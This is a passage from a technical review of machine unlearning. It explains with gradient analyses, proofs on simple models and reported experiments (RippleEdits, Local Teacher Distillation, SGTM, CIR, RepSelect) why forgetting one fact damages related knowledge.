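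In John's case, a cut that only counted facts would treat removing the fact about his insulin and removing the purpose of insulin as equally good. The cut would have to weight each fact by how much other knowledge depends on it. Even a well-chosen cut makes the forget set larger, which does further damage. Wei and colleagues found that larger forget sets broke up more of the supporting facts, but the model's utility also fell.

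### When related facts ought to change

The question of which related facts should change came up earlier in research on knowledge editing, which replaces a fact in a model instead of removing it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that a successful edit has to carry its consequences with it. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to another team, the league he plays in may have to change too. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests this with six criteria, which they illustrate by giving the musician Prince an additional sibling:

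1. Logical generalization: the new sibling should also have Prince as a sibling.
2. Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include the new sibling's.
3. Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should change as well.
4. Subject aliasing: the edit should hold for "Prince Roger Nelson" too.
5. Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
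6. Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

The first four criteria cover facts that should change after an edit, and the last two cover facts that should not. Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on models that are now old, and average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. On GPT-2 XL, accuracy was between 34% and 39% on relation specificity, which covers unrelated facts about the edited subject. The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the edits caused it to get more than 60% of them wrong.

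Editing has an advantage over unlearning because the new fact determines the correct answers to many related questions. If an edit gives Prince another sibling, for example, a question about that sibling's profession has a correct answer. Unlearning removes a fact without replacing it, so the developer has to decide how much of the surrounding knowledge to remove as well.

Some of the criteria easily carry over to unlearning. A model that has forgotten a fact about Prince should not reveal it when asked about him by his full name, and FaithUn's multi-hop questions resemble the two compositionality tests. Relation specificity raises the earlier dispute again. Suppose the model has to forget that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister. By analogy with this criterion, it should still know who Prince's mother is. But if it also knows who Tyka Nelson's mother is, anyone can infer that the two are siblings,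 so the rule of no inference requires it to lose one of these facts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that even for edits, it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts should be affected.

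## How an update on one fact changes the answer to another

All of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, including answers about related facts a developer wants to keep. A short calculation shows roughly how much an update to unlearn one fact changes the answer to another.

### The effect of one step

Suppose a model must forget Rowling's date of birth but keep Mandela's. Write $L_f(\theta)$ for the loss (prediction error) on the question about Rowling and $L_q(\theta)$ for the loss on the question about Mandela. The gradients $g_f$ and $g_q$ are the directions in which a change of parameters raises each loss fastest. One step of gradient ascent moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_f$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on Mandela's date changes by

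$$L_q(\theta + \eta g_f) - L_q(\theta) \approx \eta\, g_q \cdot g_f = \eta\, \|g_q\|\,\|g_f\| \cos\varphi$$

The inner product $g_q \cdot g_f$ multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results, and $\varphi$ is the angle between them. The loss on Rowling's date rises by $\eta\|g_f\|^2$. So if the gradients are equally long and the cosine of the angle is 0.3, the loss on Mandela's date rises 30% as much. At a cosine of zero it stays the same, and at a negative cosine it falls. The inner product doesn't depend on the order of the two questions, so a step of the same size against Mandela's date would change the loss on Rowling's by the same amount.

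*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) bases an unlearning method on this approximation and estimates its error. For the example used to compute the step, the neglected part is at most $\eta\lambda/2$ of the estimate, where $\lambda$ is the greatest curvature of the loss. With a step size of 0.0001 and a curvature of 200, that is 1%. The approximation can be much worse for a neighbor, because the estimate shrinks with the cosine but the bound on the error doesn't. With these values and a cosine of 0.01, the error could be as large as the estimate.

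Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, calculated these inner products throughout unlearning. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget 5% of TOFU's authors. At each step, the effect on retained data was about as large as the effect on the forget set, and the two rose and fell together. Wang and colleagues mostly attribute this to gradient ascent continuing to lower the probability of tokens that the model has already forgotten. When they weighted each token by its current probability, so that updates weakened as the token was forgotten, the damage to retained data was much smaller relative to the amount of forgetting.

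### Why similar questions have aligned gradients

The last layer of a language model multiplies the hidden state $h$, its final representation of the text so far, by a matrix of weights to get a score for every possible next token. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) shows that the gradient for this matrix is the product of $h$ and the prediction error $\delta$. The error is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. For one token from each question, the inner product of the two gradients is therefore

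$$(\delta_q \cdot \delta_f)\,(h_q \cdot h_f)$$

Lower layers have gradients of the same form, with each layer's own input in place of $h$, so a gradient step to unlearn the answer to one question tends to change the answers to other questions that the model represents similarly.

Similar representations make an effect likely, but its direction also depends on the error term. Suppose two questions have the same answer, "U.S.A.", and the model gives it a probability of 80% for each. Both errors are then $-0.2$ at that token, so their product is positive and a step against one answer weakens the other. This would produce the shortcut that Yang and colleagues described, in which a model learns to avoid "U.S.A." whatever the question. If the answers differ, the product can be near zero or negative, since making "1965" less likely makes other years more likely, perhaps including the right one for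 Mandela.

Studies of language models give this account mixed support. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the RippleEdits benchmark to compare gradients for pairs of related facts. The cosine similarity between the gradients correlated at up to 0.85 with how well an edit carried over to facts that should change with it. Gradient similarity also accounted for a failure to handle negation. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar.

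However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same after an edit, which are the closest counterpart to the neighbors in unlearning. *PrivUn* found a moderate correlation between gradient similarity and damage from unlearning, though. The evidence is therefore stronger for intended changes than for unintended ones.

### Deleting one point in linear regression

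We can't infer much about a long run of unlearning from a single step, so Dolgova and Stich study models simple enough to solve exactly, starting with linear regression. The model predicts a number $x \cdot \theta$ from a list of features $x$, which stands in for the representation. They fit it to $n$ examples whose true values include random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then take $T$ steps of gradient ascent on $x_f$, the example to be deleted.

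Each step multiplies the error on the deleted example by a growth factor $m = 1 + 2\eta\|x_f\|^2$. It also shifts the prediction for a retained example $x_q$ by an amount proportional to $x_q \cdot x_f$. Compared with a model retrained without $x_f$, the expected squared error on $x_q$ is higher by

$$\sigma^2\,(m^T - 1)^2\,\frac{(x_q \cdot x_f)^2}{\|x_f\|^4}$$

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If every feature list has length 1, $x_q \cdot x_f$ is the cosine between the two examples. The table works out the formula for a step size of 0.05.

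| Cosine with the deleted example | Share of the maximum | Excess error after 10 steps | Excess error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.06 $\sigma^2$ | 26.6 $\sigma^2$ |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 $\sigma^2$ | 8.2 $\sigma^2$ |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 $\sigma^2$ | 0.33 $\sigma^2$ |

The retrained model's squared error is about $\sigma^2$, so after 10 steps the error on the closest of these neighbors has roughly tripled, while the error on the most distant has hardly changed. Longer training raises all the losses but keeps their proportions the same. After 20 steps, the neighbor at 0.5 has lost four times as much as the neighbor at 0.9 had lost after 10, so the length of unlearning can matter more than how close a neighbor is.

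The one-step estimate was proportional to the inner product, but this result is proportional to its square. This is because the first-order effect depends on whether the model's errors on the two examples have the same sign. In a regression with many examples, those errors are almost unrelated, so the first-order effect helps about as often as it hurts and nearly averages out. This leaves the second-order effect, which always hurts. A neighbor with a cosine of $-0.9$ therefore loses as much on average as one with a cosine of 0.9.

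### Random labels

Another way to unlearn is to train the model on the forget examples with random labels. Dolgova and Stich analyze this for logistic regression with two classes. The model's score for an example, its logit, is again $x \cdot \theta$. The sign of the logit determines which class the model favors, and a logit of zero means even odds. At every step, each forget example gets a new random label, with both classes equally likely.

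With several forget examples, closeness to any one of them is no longer the right measure. What counts is the projection of $x_q$ onto their span. The span contains every vector that scaling and adding the forget examples can produce, and the projection is the point in it closest to $x_q$. Let $\alpha_q$ be the list of weights that produces this point. If training uses no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters), the logit of a retained example differs from the retrained model's by

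$$\alpha_q \cdot (z_T - z_0)$$

where $z_0$ and $z_T$ list the logits of the forget examples before and after unlearning.

Suppose two forget examples have vectors at right angles, a retained example has a cosine of 0.6 with both, and all three vectors have length 1. The retained example's weights are then 0.6 and 0.6. If unlearning lowers both forget logits from 3 to 0, the retained logit falls by $0.6 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 3 = 3.6$, which is more than either forget logit fell. A retained example that the model got right with a logit of 2 ends at $-1.6$, so the model now gets it wrong. If one forget logit had fallen by 3 and the other had risen by 3, the effects would have canceled and the retained logit would have stayed at 2. So a neighbor can be badly damaged without being very close to any single forget example, and it can be unharmed even when it is close to several.

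Dolgova and Stich also ran both methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to remove the digit 9. Accuracy on the other digits dropped relative to retraining, and it dropped more for digits whose representations were closer to those of the nines.

### Why retain training can hide the damage

Developers usually train on retained examples during unlearning to repair the harm. Dolgova and Stich prove that this training can repair it completely for the examples used and still leave the model wrong on others. Their proof applies when training runs to convergence on the whole retain set and weight decay approaches zero.

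For example, suppose a model has two features. The only retained example is $x_r = (1, 0)$, the forget example is $x_f = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the retrained model has parameters $(2, 0)$. Training on random labels moves the forget example's logit toward 0 (even odds), while training on the retained example keeps its logit at 2. Only the parameters $(2, -2.67)$ give both logits.

| Example | Features | Retrained logit | Unlearned logit |
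|---|---|---|---|
| Retained, used in training | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Forget | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Unseen, halfway between them | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Unseen, just past the forget example | (0.76, 0.72) | 1.52 | −0.4 |

The unlearned model's output exactly matches the retrained model's on the retained example, $x_r$. The unlearned model is less confident on the unseen example halfway between $x_r$ and the forget example, $x_f$, and it misclassifies the unseen example just past $x_f$. The logit error on an unseen example is proportional to its coefficient on $x_f$. The misclassified example equals $1.2\,x_f - 0.2\,x_r$, and the logit error on $x_f$ is 1.6, so its logit is off by $1.2 \times 1.6 = 1.92$.

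A fair test therefore needs neighbors that are as close to the target as the retained ones but were not used in training. In this case, a developer who tested only on the retained example would find no damage. The same applies to language models if the retain set includes the benchmark's neighbor questions, and it may be why Ko and colleagues kept finding new failures after adding the old ones to the retain set.

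### Target mismatch and Local Teacher Distillation

In the example with two features, the problem arises because random labels impose a logit of 0 on the forget example, while a retrained model would give it 1.6. If training had aimed for 1.6, the parameters would have stayed at $(2, 0)$ and the model would have been right on every unseen example. Dolgova and Stich call this conflict target mismatch. The unlearning method sets a target for the forget examples that retraining would not produce, and the difference also changes the model's outputs on similar examples.

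The main experiment removes half of the couch images from the training set of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A model retrained without those images still recognizes 47% of them as couches because it has learned from the other half. Unlearning should therefore aim to match the retrained model's predictions on the removed images, rather than the original labels or random ones.

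Getting the right targets would require the retrained model, so their method, Local Teacher Distillation, approximates them with a small substitute:

1. Find the 1,000 retained images whose representations are closest to the average of the removed images.
2. Train a small network, the teacher, from scratch on those 1,000 images with their true labels.
3. Have the teacher assign class probabilities to the removed images, and keep the three highest for each.
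4. Continue training the original model on the retained images with their true labels and on the removed images with the teacher's probabilities.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the parameters would differ if the model had not been trained on the removed images. AMUN trains the model on copies of those images, slightly altered so that the model misclassifies them. The best score in each column is the one closest to the score from retraining.

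| Method | Retained couches | Removed couches | Unseen couches | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Random labels | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| AMUN | 87.0 | 67.4 | 54.4 | 72.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

Overall accuracy again does not reveal the local damage. Influence unlearning scores within a point of retraining on all test images but 18 points below it on unseen couch images. The contrast was greater when Dolgova and Stich removed 90% of the couch images. Influence unlearning then scored 98% on retained images overall but 18% on the retained couch images, where retraining scored 99%.

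Local Teacher Distillation came closest to retraining on both the retained and the removed couches. On unseen couches, which are the better test according to the theory, it scored 6.6 points below retraining, while random labels and AMUN scored slightly above it. Those two methods also forgot much less, which may be why they did less harm. The comparison on unseen couches is uncertain because the class has only 100 test images and results varied by several points between runs. With 90% of the couches removed, Local Teacher Distillation scored 23 points below retraining on the retained couches, even though it had trained on them, so practical training can fall well short of the exact repair in the proof.

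A teacher trained on the 1,000 nearest images recognized 48% of the removed couches, almost the same as the retrained model, while one trained on 1,000 random retained images recognized 0.3%. Dolgova and Stich take this as evidence that closeness matters most. A simpler explanation is that 1,000 random images would include only about five couches, too few to learn the class from.

In tests on five other classes, the method was closest to retraining on the overall measures every time, and best or second best within the affected class.

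### What the proofs assume

The proofs cover models that adjust one layer of weights on top of fixed features. The regression result also assumes more examples than features. The random-label results assume that there are at least as many features as examples and that the reference models fit the training data exactly. Language models learn their own features, predict long sequences of tokens, and don't fit all of their training text. Dolgova and Stich's experiments use only image classifiers.

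The assumption that features stay fixed may be less of a problem than it seems. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, the distance from the forget set changed by less than 2.8% for 95% of retained examples while the paper's own method unlearned part of RWKU. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) measured the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly training on each example affects the model's output on every other. Fine-tuning a language model changed the kernel's size but barely changed its pattern, which kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on earlier evidence that the relative influence of one text on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

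In a long run of gradient ascent, the updates don't shrink, so weights can keep growing and make training unstable, as *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows. The features could then shift far more than in ordinary fine-tuning, and similarity measured beforehand would be a less reliable guide to how an update on one fact affects the answer to another.

The optimizer also affects the calculation. Language models are usually trained with optimizers that take larger steps for some parameters than for others. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) gives the relevant quantity in this case as $g_q^\top H g_f$, where the matrix $H$ describes the rescaling. For example, the gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have an inner product of zero, so a plain gradient step to forget one fact doesn't affect the other. If the optimizer doubles the step for the first parameter and halves it for the second, the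 result is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and forgetting one fact harms its neighbor.

Local Teacher Distillation is also hard to transfer to language models. A small image classifier can learn from 1,000 photographs, but 1,000 passages about a target's neighbors are too few to teach a model a language. If the teacher started from the original model instead, it would keep the target knowledge. Dolgova and Stich had a similar problem when they built a teacher on the original classifier's representations. The teacher recognized 98.5% of the removed couches, and the model trained from it forgot almost nothing.

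The idea of target mismatch may still apply to language models. A model that had never read about Rowling would probably guess a plausible year of birth. Training a model to reply "I don't know" sets a target that retraining without that text wouldn't produce, which might help explain why refusals spread to questions about neighbors. These experiments didn't test this explanation by comparing refusals with plausible guesses at the same level of forgetting. The broader prediction has some direct support. *What Should LLMs Forget* found greater losses on retained examples closer to the forget set, and it uses that finding to choose which neighbors to train on most.

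### When no small update avoids the damage

Even with better targets, some conflicts have no local solution. Chen and colleagues ask when a single small update can improve forgetting without raising the average loss on the retain set. Write $g_r$ for the gradient of that average loss, $g_f$ for the gradient of the loss on the forget set, and $\Delta$ for the update. The update has to satisfy three conditions:

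$$g_f \cdot \Delta \ge Q, \qquad g_r \cdot \Delta \le 0, \qquad \|\Delta\| \le R$$

$Q$ is the increase in forget loss that the developer demands, and $R$ limits the size of the update so that the first-order approximation holds. When the angle $\theta$ between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, such an update exists only if

$$Q \le R\,\|g_f\| \sin\theta$$

The developer's best update moves at right angles to $g_r$, and the forget gradient's component in that direction has size $\|g_f\|\sin\theta$. Without the retain condition, an update of the same size could raise the forget loss by $R\|g_f\|$, so $\sin\theta$ is the fraction of that increase the developer can get without raising the retain loss. If the forget and retain data are identical, the angle is zero and any forgetting does damage.

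*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports cosines of 0.990 and 0.999 between these gradients in two ordinary image classifiers, so only 14% and 4.5% of the forgetting update would avoid affecting the retained data. In networks trained until they "grokked", meaning that they began to generalize long after fitting their training data, the gradients were closer to right angles, so more of the update would avoid affecting the retained data. The grokked networks also suffered less damage from unlearning.

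Whether damage is unavoidable in this sense depends on how much forgetting the developer demands at each step. Unless the gradients are exactly parallel, a small enough $Q$ satisfies the condition, so requiring less forgetting may avoid the damage. But the condition may become harder to satisfy as unlearning goes on. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with an image classifier, the inner product of the two gradients rose from one round of training to the next. They propose stopping unlearning when the condition fails.

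They also tested a language model, Llama-2-7B, on a version of TOFU. The average inner product was 0.00061 when the retain set included paraphrases of the forget set and 0.00040 when it didn't. The difference is in the expected direction, but a retain set that paraphrases the forget set is an extreme case, because it trains the model to keep what it is supposed to forget. One version of their method, designed to improve the retain loss at every step, made it slightly worse on this model. A smaller learning rate fixed that, which suggests the original steps were too large for the first-order approximation.

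An update can also meet the condition and still harm individual neighbors, because the condition uses the average retain loss. For example, the update might raise the loss on Mandela's date of birth but lower it on enough other answers to leave the average unchanged. Protecting every neighbor requires a separate condition for each, and these can conflict with forgetting even when the average doesn't. Suppose the gradient for "When was Rowling born?" were the sum of the gradients for "When was Mandela born?" and "Where was Rowling born?" Any small update that raised the loss on the first question would then have to raise it on at least one of the other two. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a related result for single directions in a model's weights. Where the forget and retain gradients strongly conflict along a direction, a step along it that improves one objective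 worsens the other.

All of these results take the model's representations as given. A model that encoded the same facts with less overlap would have less closely aligned gradients, so it could forget more without damaging other facts. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests this possibility by changing how models are initially trained.

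## Tests of whether shared representations cause the damage

Several studies described so far found that unlearning does more damage to knowledge that the model represents similarly to the target. That fits the inner-product argument, but it doesn't prove that shared representations cause the damage, because questions with similar representations usually have other things in common. The questions about Rowling's and Mandela's dates of birth have the same wording and the same kind of answer, and facts about one subject often come from the same documents. Any of these similarities might explain why unlearning one fact damages another.

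*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores how strongly each fact in a forget set connects to other facts, and calls this entanglement. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the correlation turned negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, averaging −0.14 to −0.25, so better-connected facts were now recalled less often. The paper attributes this to shared parameters, which gradient ascent changes repeatedly. But a well-connected fact probably also comes up more often in the forget set, so training would act on it more often even if it shared no parameters with other facts. The effect is also small, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation. Under another unlearning method, WHP, the correlation stayed positive.

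To test whether shared representations cause the damage, researchers have to change how much the representations overlap while keeping everything else the same. They have tried this by training models with different amounts of overlap and by removing the shared part from the unlearning update.

### Training models that keep biology apart

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt note that earlier studies of entanglement varied the data or the unlearning algorithm but kept the model fixed. They varied the model instead, training six small language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, then using the same data and algorithms to make every model forget biology.

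They controlled the overlap with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training technique that confines a subject to a chosen part of the network. In each block of the model, they set aside a small "biology subnetwork" consisting of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the feed-forward layer. SGTM then treats the training text in three ways:

- Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, update only the biology subnetwork.
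- For a random 10% of the other text, SGTM switches the biology subnetwork off, so the rest of the model has to learn that text without it.
- The remaining 90% of the other text updates all the parameters as usual.

Of the six models, one was trained without SGTM, one was trained with it throughout, and the other four were trained with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training steps.

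To check that this worked, the researchers gave each model 1,024 passages on each subject and averaged the final-layer activations over each passage. The variance entanglement score compares how spread out these averages are within each subject with how far apart the subjects are. If the biology passages move away from the rest and the spread stays the same, the score falls. It fell as the share of SGTM training rose, and two other measures showed the same trend. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% SGTM training, which left three entangled models and three separated ones.

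They applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) is a version of GradDiff that gives each forget-set token a weight of $p^{0.1}$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently assigns to it. This weighting is mild, since a token with a probability of 0.001 still counts half as much as one the model is sure of. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) doesn't use the forget set at all. It minimizes

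$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the model's $n$ original parameters. The second term rewards moving away from them, and the model loses biology because nothing in the training protects it. The third method was RMU.

The models had different losses before unlearning, so the researchers measured each model's changes from its own starting point. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, a 49% increase in perplexity. The table shows how many times greater the damage was in the most entangled model than in the separated ones. The adjacent topics are medicine, chemistry and earth science.

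| Method | Retained topics | Adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times | Slightly more, within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear difference |

The result is clearest for WGA, where the models fell into the same two groups as on the entanglement score. For WDR, the margins of error overlap on the retained topics too. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, and the model with 20% SGTM training did about as well as the separated ones, which doesn't fit the pattern.

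The adjacent topics are the better test of over-forgetting because they are closest to biology and none of the methods trained on them. Separation clearly protected them under WGA, but the evidence that it did so under the other two methods is weak.

### What else SGTM may have changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone. SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of parameters, so unlearning might do less harm because it mostly changes parameters that other subjects rarely use. They define entanglement to include shared parameters, so this is partly the effect they wanted to test, but the experiment can't show that overlapping representations alone cause the damage.

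The separated models may also have learned less biology, since biology articles could update only a small part of the network. Measuring each model from its own starting loss doesn't fully solve this, because the same 0.4 rise in loss might mean losing a few facts in one model and many in another.

A useful control would be to apply SGTM to a random 3.7% of articles instead of the biology articles. This would alter the training procedure in the same way without separating any subject. If those models also forgot biology with less damage, something other than separation would be responsible for the reduction.

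The experiment rules out differences in the unlearning data and algorithm as explanations for the damage, which earlier studies could not. It is evidence that entanglement between whole subjects contributes to the damage in small models. It doesn't show whether the same holds for two individual facts, such as Rowling's and Mandela's dates of birth, because the researchers measured prediction error on articles and didn't test particular facts.

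### How the update for Paris overlaps with the one for Madrid

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, change the update rather than the original model. They first calculated the update that would make Llama-3.2-1B unlearn "The capital of France is Paris", then computed its cosine similarity with the updates for other sentences.

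| Sentence | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 0.84 |
| The original fact in German | 0.54 |
| The original fact in Spanish | 0.48 |
| The original fact in Russian | 0.16 |
| The original fact in Portuguese | 0.04 |
| Facts about what substances contain, such as sodium in salt | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| The library is quiet | −0.01 |

Sondej and Yang write that unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also unlearns that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. However, *RepSelect*, a later paper by the same researchers and Adam Mahdi, explains that the figure comes from a single pass through the model, with no unlearning. By the inner-product argument, a small unlearning step would raise the loss on Madrid 84% as much as the loss on Paris if the two gradients were equally long.

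The update has much more in common with an English sentence about Spain than with the same fact about France in Portuguese. Most of it therefore seems to relate to the English wording, or to capitals in general, rather than to France. The test can't show which, because the sentences about Paris and Madrid share both their wording and the relation they express.

The overlap comes from the two factors in each layer's update, the activations entering the layer and the gradient coming back to it. Sondej and Yang found that the activations just before the answer were very similar across different facts, and the gradients somewhat less similar. Suppose a layer encodes the sentence about France as $(3, 1, 0)$ and the one about Spain as $(3, 0, 1)$, where the first number represents what all sentences about capitals share. The cosine between these vectors is 0.9. Setting the first number to zero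 in both vectors reduces the cosine to zero but keeps the part of the France vector that is specific to France.

Sondej and Yang wanted an update on the fact that Paris is the capital of France to carry over to a rewording, "France's capital is Paris", but not to the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They first tried to block the harmful part of the update, using a third fact, Italy's capital, to predict which weight changes would harm the fact about Spain. The unwanted effect was 33% as large as the wanted one when they blocked individual weights, and 5% as large when they blocked whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. Each column corresponds to one entry of the activations and each row to one entry of the gradient, so this result suggests that the damage comes from particular activations and gradients rather than from scattered weights.

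### Removing what the texts have in common

A single entry of the activations usually helps encode several things, so blocking it also removes some of what is specific to the target. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) removes shared directions instead of single entries:

1. Run the forget texts through the model, and record the activations entering each feed-forward layer and the gradients coming back to it.
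2. Find the average activation and remove each activation's component in that direction.
3. Find the 24 directions in which the remaining activations vary most, known as principal components, and remove those components too.
4. Do the same to the gradients, using 36 principal components.
5. Multiply the remaining activations and gradients to get the update.

For an activation $a$, with the average direction $m$ and the principal components $v_i$ all scaled to length 1, steps 2 and 3 are

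$$a' = a - (a \cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{clean}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24} (a' \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

CIR is based on the assumption that anything common to many texts is not specific to the facts the model should forget. Removing only the average of the activations worked poorly, but removing their first few principal components made a large difference.

Sondej and Yang used CIR to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B and report 30 times less disruption than with existing methods. This figure reflects their stopping rules. They stopped CIR when the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%, but let the other methods continue to 3% because none of those had lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point at 0.1%. CIR forgot more with a much smaller rise in WikiText loss, but it also used a new loss function, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the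 improvement came from removing shared directions.

A smaller experiment does isolate that step. The researchers used Circuit Breakers, an existing loss that pushes the activations for forget texts away from their original values, with and without removing the shared directions. Both versions were allowed to raise the WikiText loss by 0.5%. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model on related facts, and tested it on cybersecurity questions. Removing the shared directions lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 13.5 points, depending on which layers they changed. With the best choice of layers, accuracy was 43.7% instead of 57.2%.

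### RepSelect

*RepSelect* shrinks the shared directions instead of deleting them:

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)(a \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The directions $v_i$ come from a decomposition of the forget set's weight gradient, and $\lambda_i$ measures how prominent each one is. By default, the method uses the 512 most prominent directions. If a direction's $\lambda_i$ is ten times the smallest among these, the method keeps a tenth of the component along that direction. It treats the gradients backpropagated to each layer the same way.

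The researchers also measured where different methods make their changes. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they found the 50 directions in which activations for the hazardous biology texts varied most. Those directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on ordinary biology texts. Of the part of the update that fell within all the directions analyzed, 33–41% was in these 50 for existing methods, compared with about 6% for RepSelect.

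By the paper's own figures, the most prominent directions are more typical of the forget set, relative to ordinary biology, than the least prominent ones. The paper describes the reverse, calling the most prominent directions shared and the least prominent specific to the forget set. The top ten directions account for 19.3% of the variation on the forget texts and 4.5% on the retained ones, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400, the ratio is 1.4. Changing the prominent directions is risky because the model also relies on them heavily when processing the retained texts.

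This suggests choosing the directions from the retained texts, which the researchers now recommend. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B had to forget ten people from RWKU. After an attempt to reteach the knowledge, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 37.5% when the directions came from the forget set and 23.8% when they came from the retain set. On hazardous knowledge, the results differed by less than a point.

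The best causal evidence in the paper comes from comparing the method with and without the shrinking step. Every version had the same disruption limit, a KL divergence of 0.01 between the model's predictions on WikiText before and after unlearning. Plain gradient ascent failed to remove the knowledge within that limit, while nearly all the versions with shrinking did better. Since the model, texts and loss were the same, the difference must come from the update directions. The full method reduced the average probability of the correct answers on hazardous biology from 16.0% to 2.0%, compared with 13.7% for NPO, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

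These results concern general text, though, and neither paper's main comparisons include questions about neighbors. Methods held to the same limit on WikiText can also do different amounts of damage elsewhere. When the researchers raised that limit to 0.1 and then 0.3, RepSelect's MMLU accuracy fell from an original 71.3% to 61.4% and 49.4%, while the other methods stayed between 68% and 72%. Avoiding the prominent directions seems to protect other knowledge only while the update is small.

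### Tigers and lions

In image classifiers, researchers can intervene differently, by freezing the layers that all classes share. Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, trained a classifier on photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings of 26 kinds of object. When they made it forget sketches of tigers, its accuracy on lions, the most similar of the other classes, fell by 75%. Forgetting sketches of lions lowered accuracy on tigers by only 9%, although the measured similarity was almost the same in both directions. Similarity therefore can't be the only thing that determines the damage.

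They then varied how much of the network could change during unlearning. The last column gives the correlation, across retained classes, between similarity to tigers and loss of accuracy. Accuracy on retained classes was 96.0% before unlearning.

| Parts trained | Error on tiger sketches | Accuracy on retained classes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layers only | 60.6% | 92.1% | 0.52 |
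| With small adapters in the last shared stage | 66.6% | 89.3% | 0.54 |
| With small adapters in the last two shared stages | 62.7% | 87.0% | 0.64 |
| With the whole last shared stage | 96.1% | 77.9% | 0.76 |

The correlation with similarity was weakest when the shared layers were frozen, but that classifier also forgot much less than the one in the last row. The first and third rows are a fairer comparison because those classifiers forgot about equally well. In that comparison, changing the shared layers lowered retained accuracy by an extra 5.1 points and raised the correlation from 0.52 to 0.64.

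This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only 25 retained classes, and most of the correlation comes from lions. All four versions also include a training term designed to spread forgetting to images that resemble the target. When Ahmed and colleagues removed this term and trained the whole last stage, the correlation was still 0.63, so some of the spread happens without it. A cleaner test would freeze the shared layers and leave this term out.

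### Networks that have grokked

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* compares the same kinds of image classifier before and after grokking. Before grokking, the forget and retain gradients were almost parallel. Afterward, their cosine similarity was 0.521 in one network and 0.426 in the other. By the sine formula in the previous section, 85% and 90% of the forgetting update, respectively, would not affect the retained data. A measure of similarity between the representations of the forget and retain data also fell from 0.459 to 0.129.

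If aligned gradients cause the damage, the grokked networks should lose much less accuracy. The results are mixed. This table shows the second network's accuracy before and after gradient ascent meant to make it forget 15% of the images in two of ten classes.

| Images | Not grokked: before, after | Grokked: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| To be forgotten | 86.3%, 75.6% | 100%, 70.9% |
| Retained training images | 79.3%, 75.2% | 100%, 81.0% |
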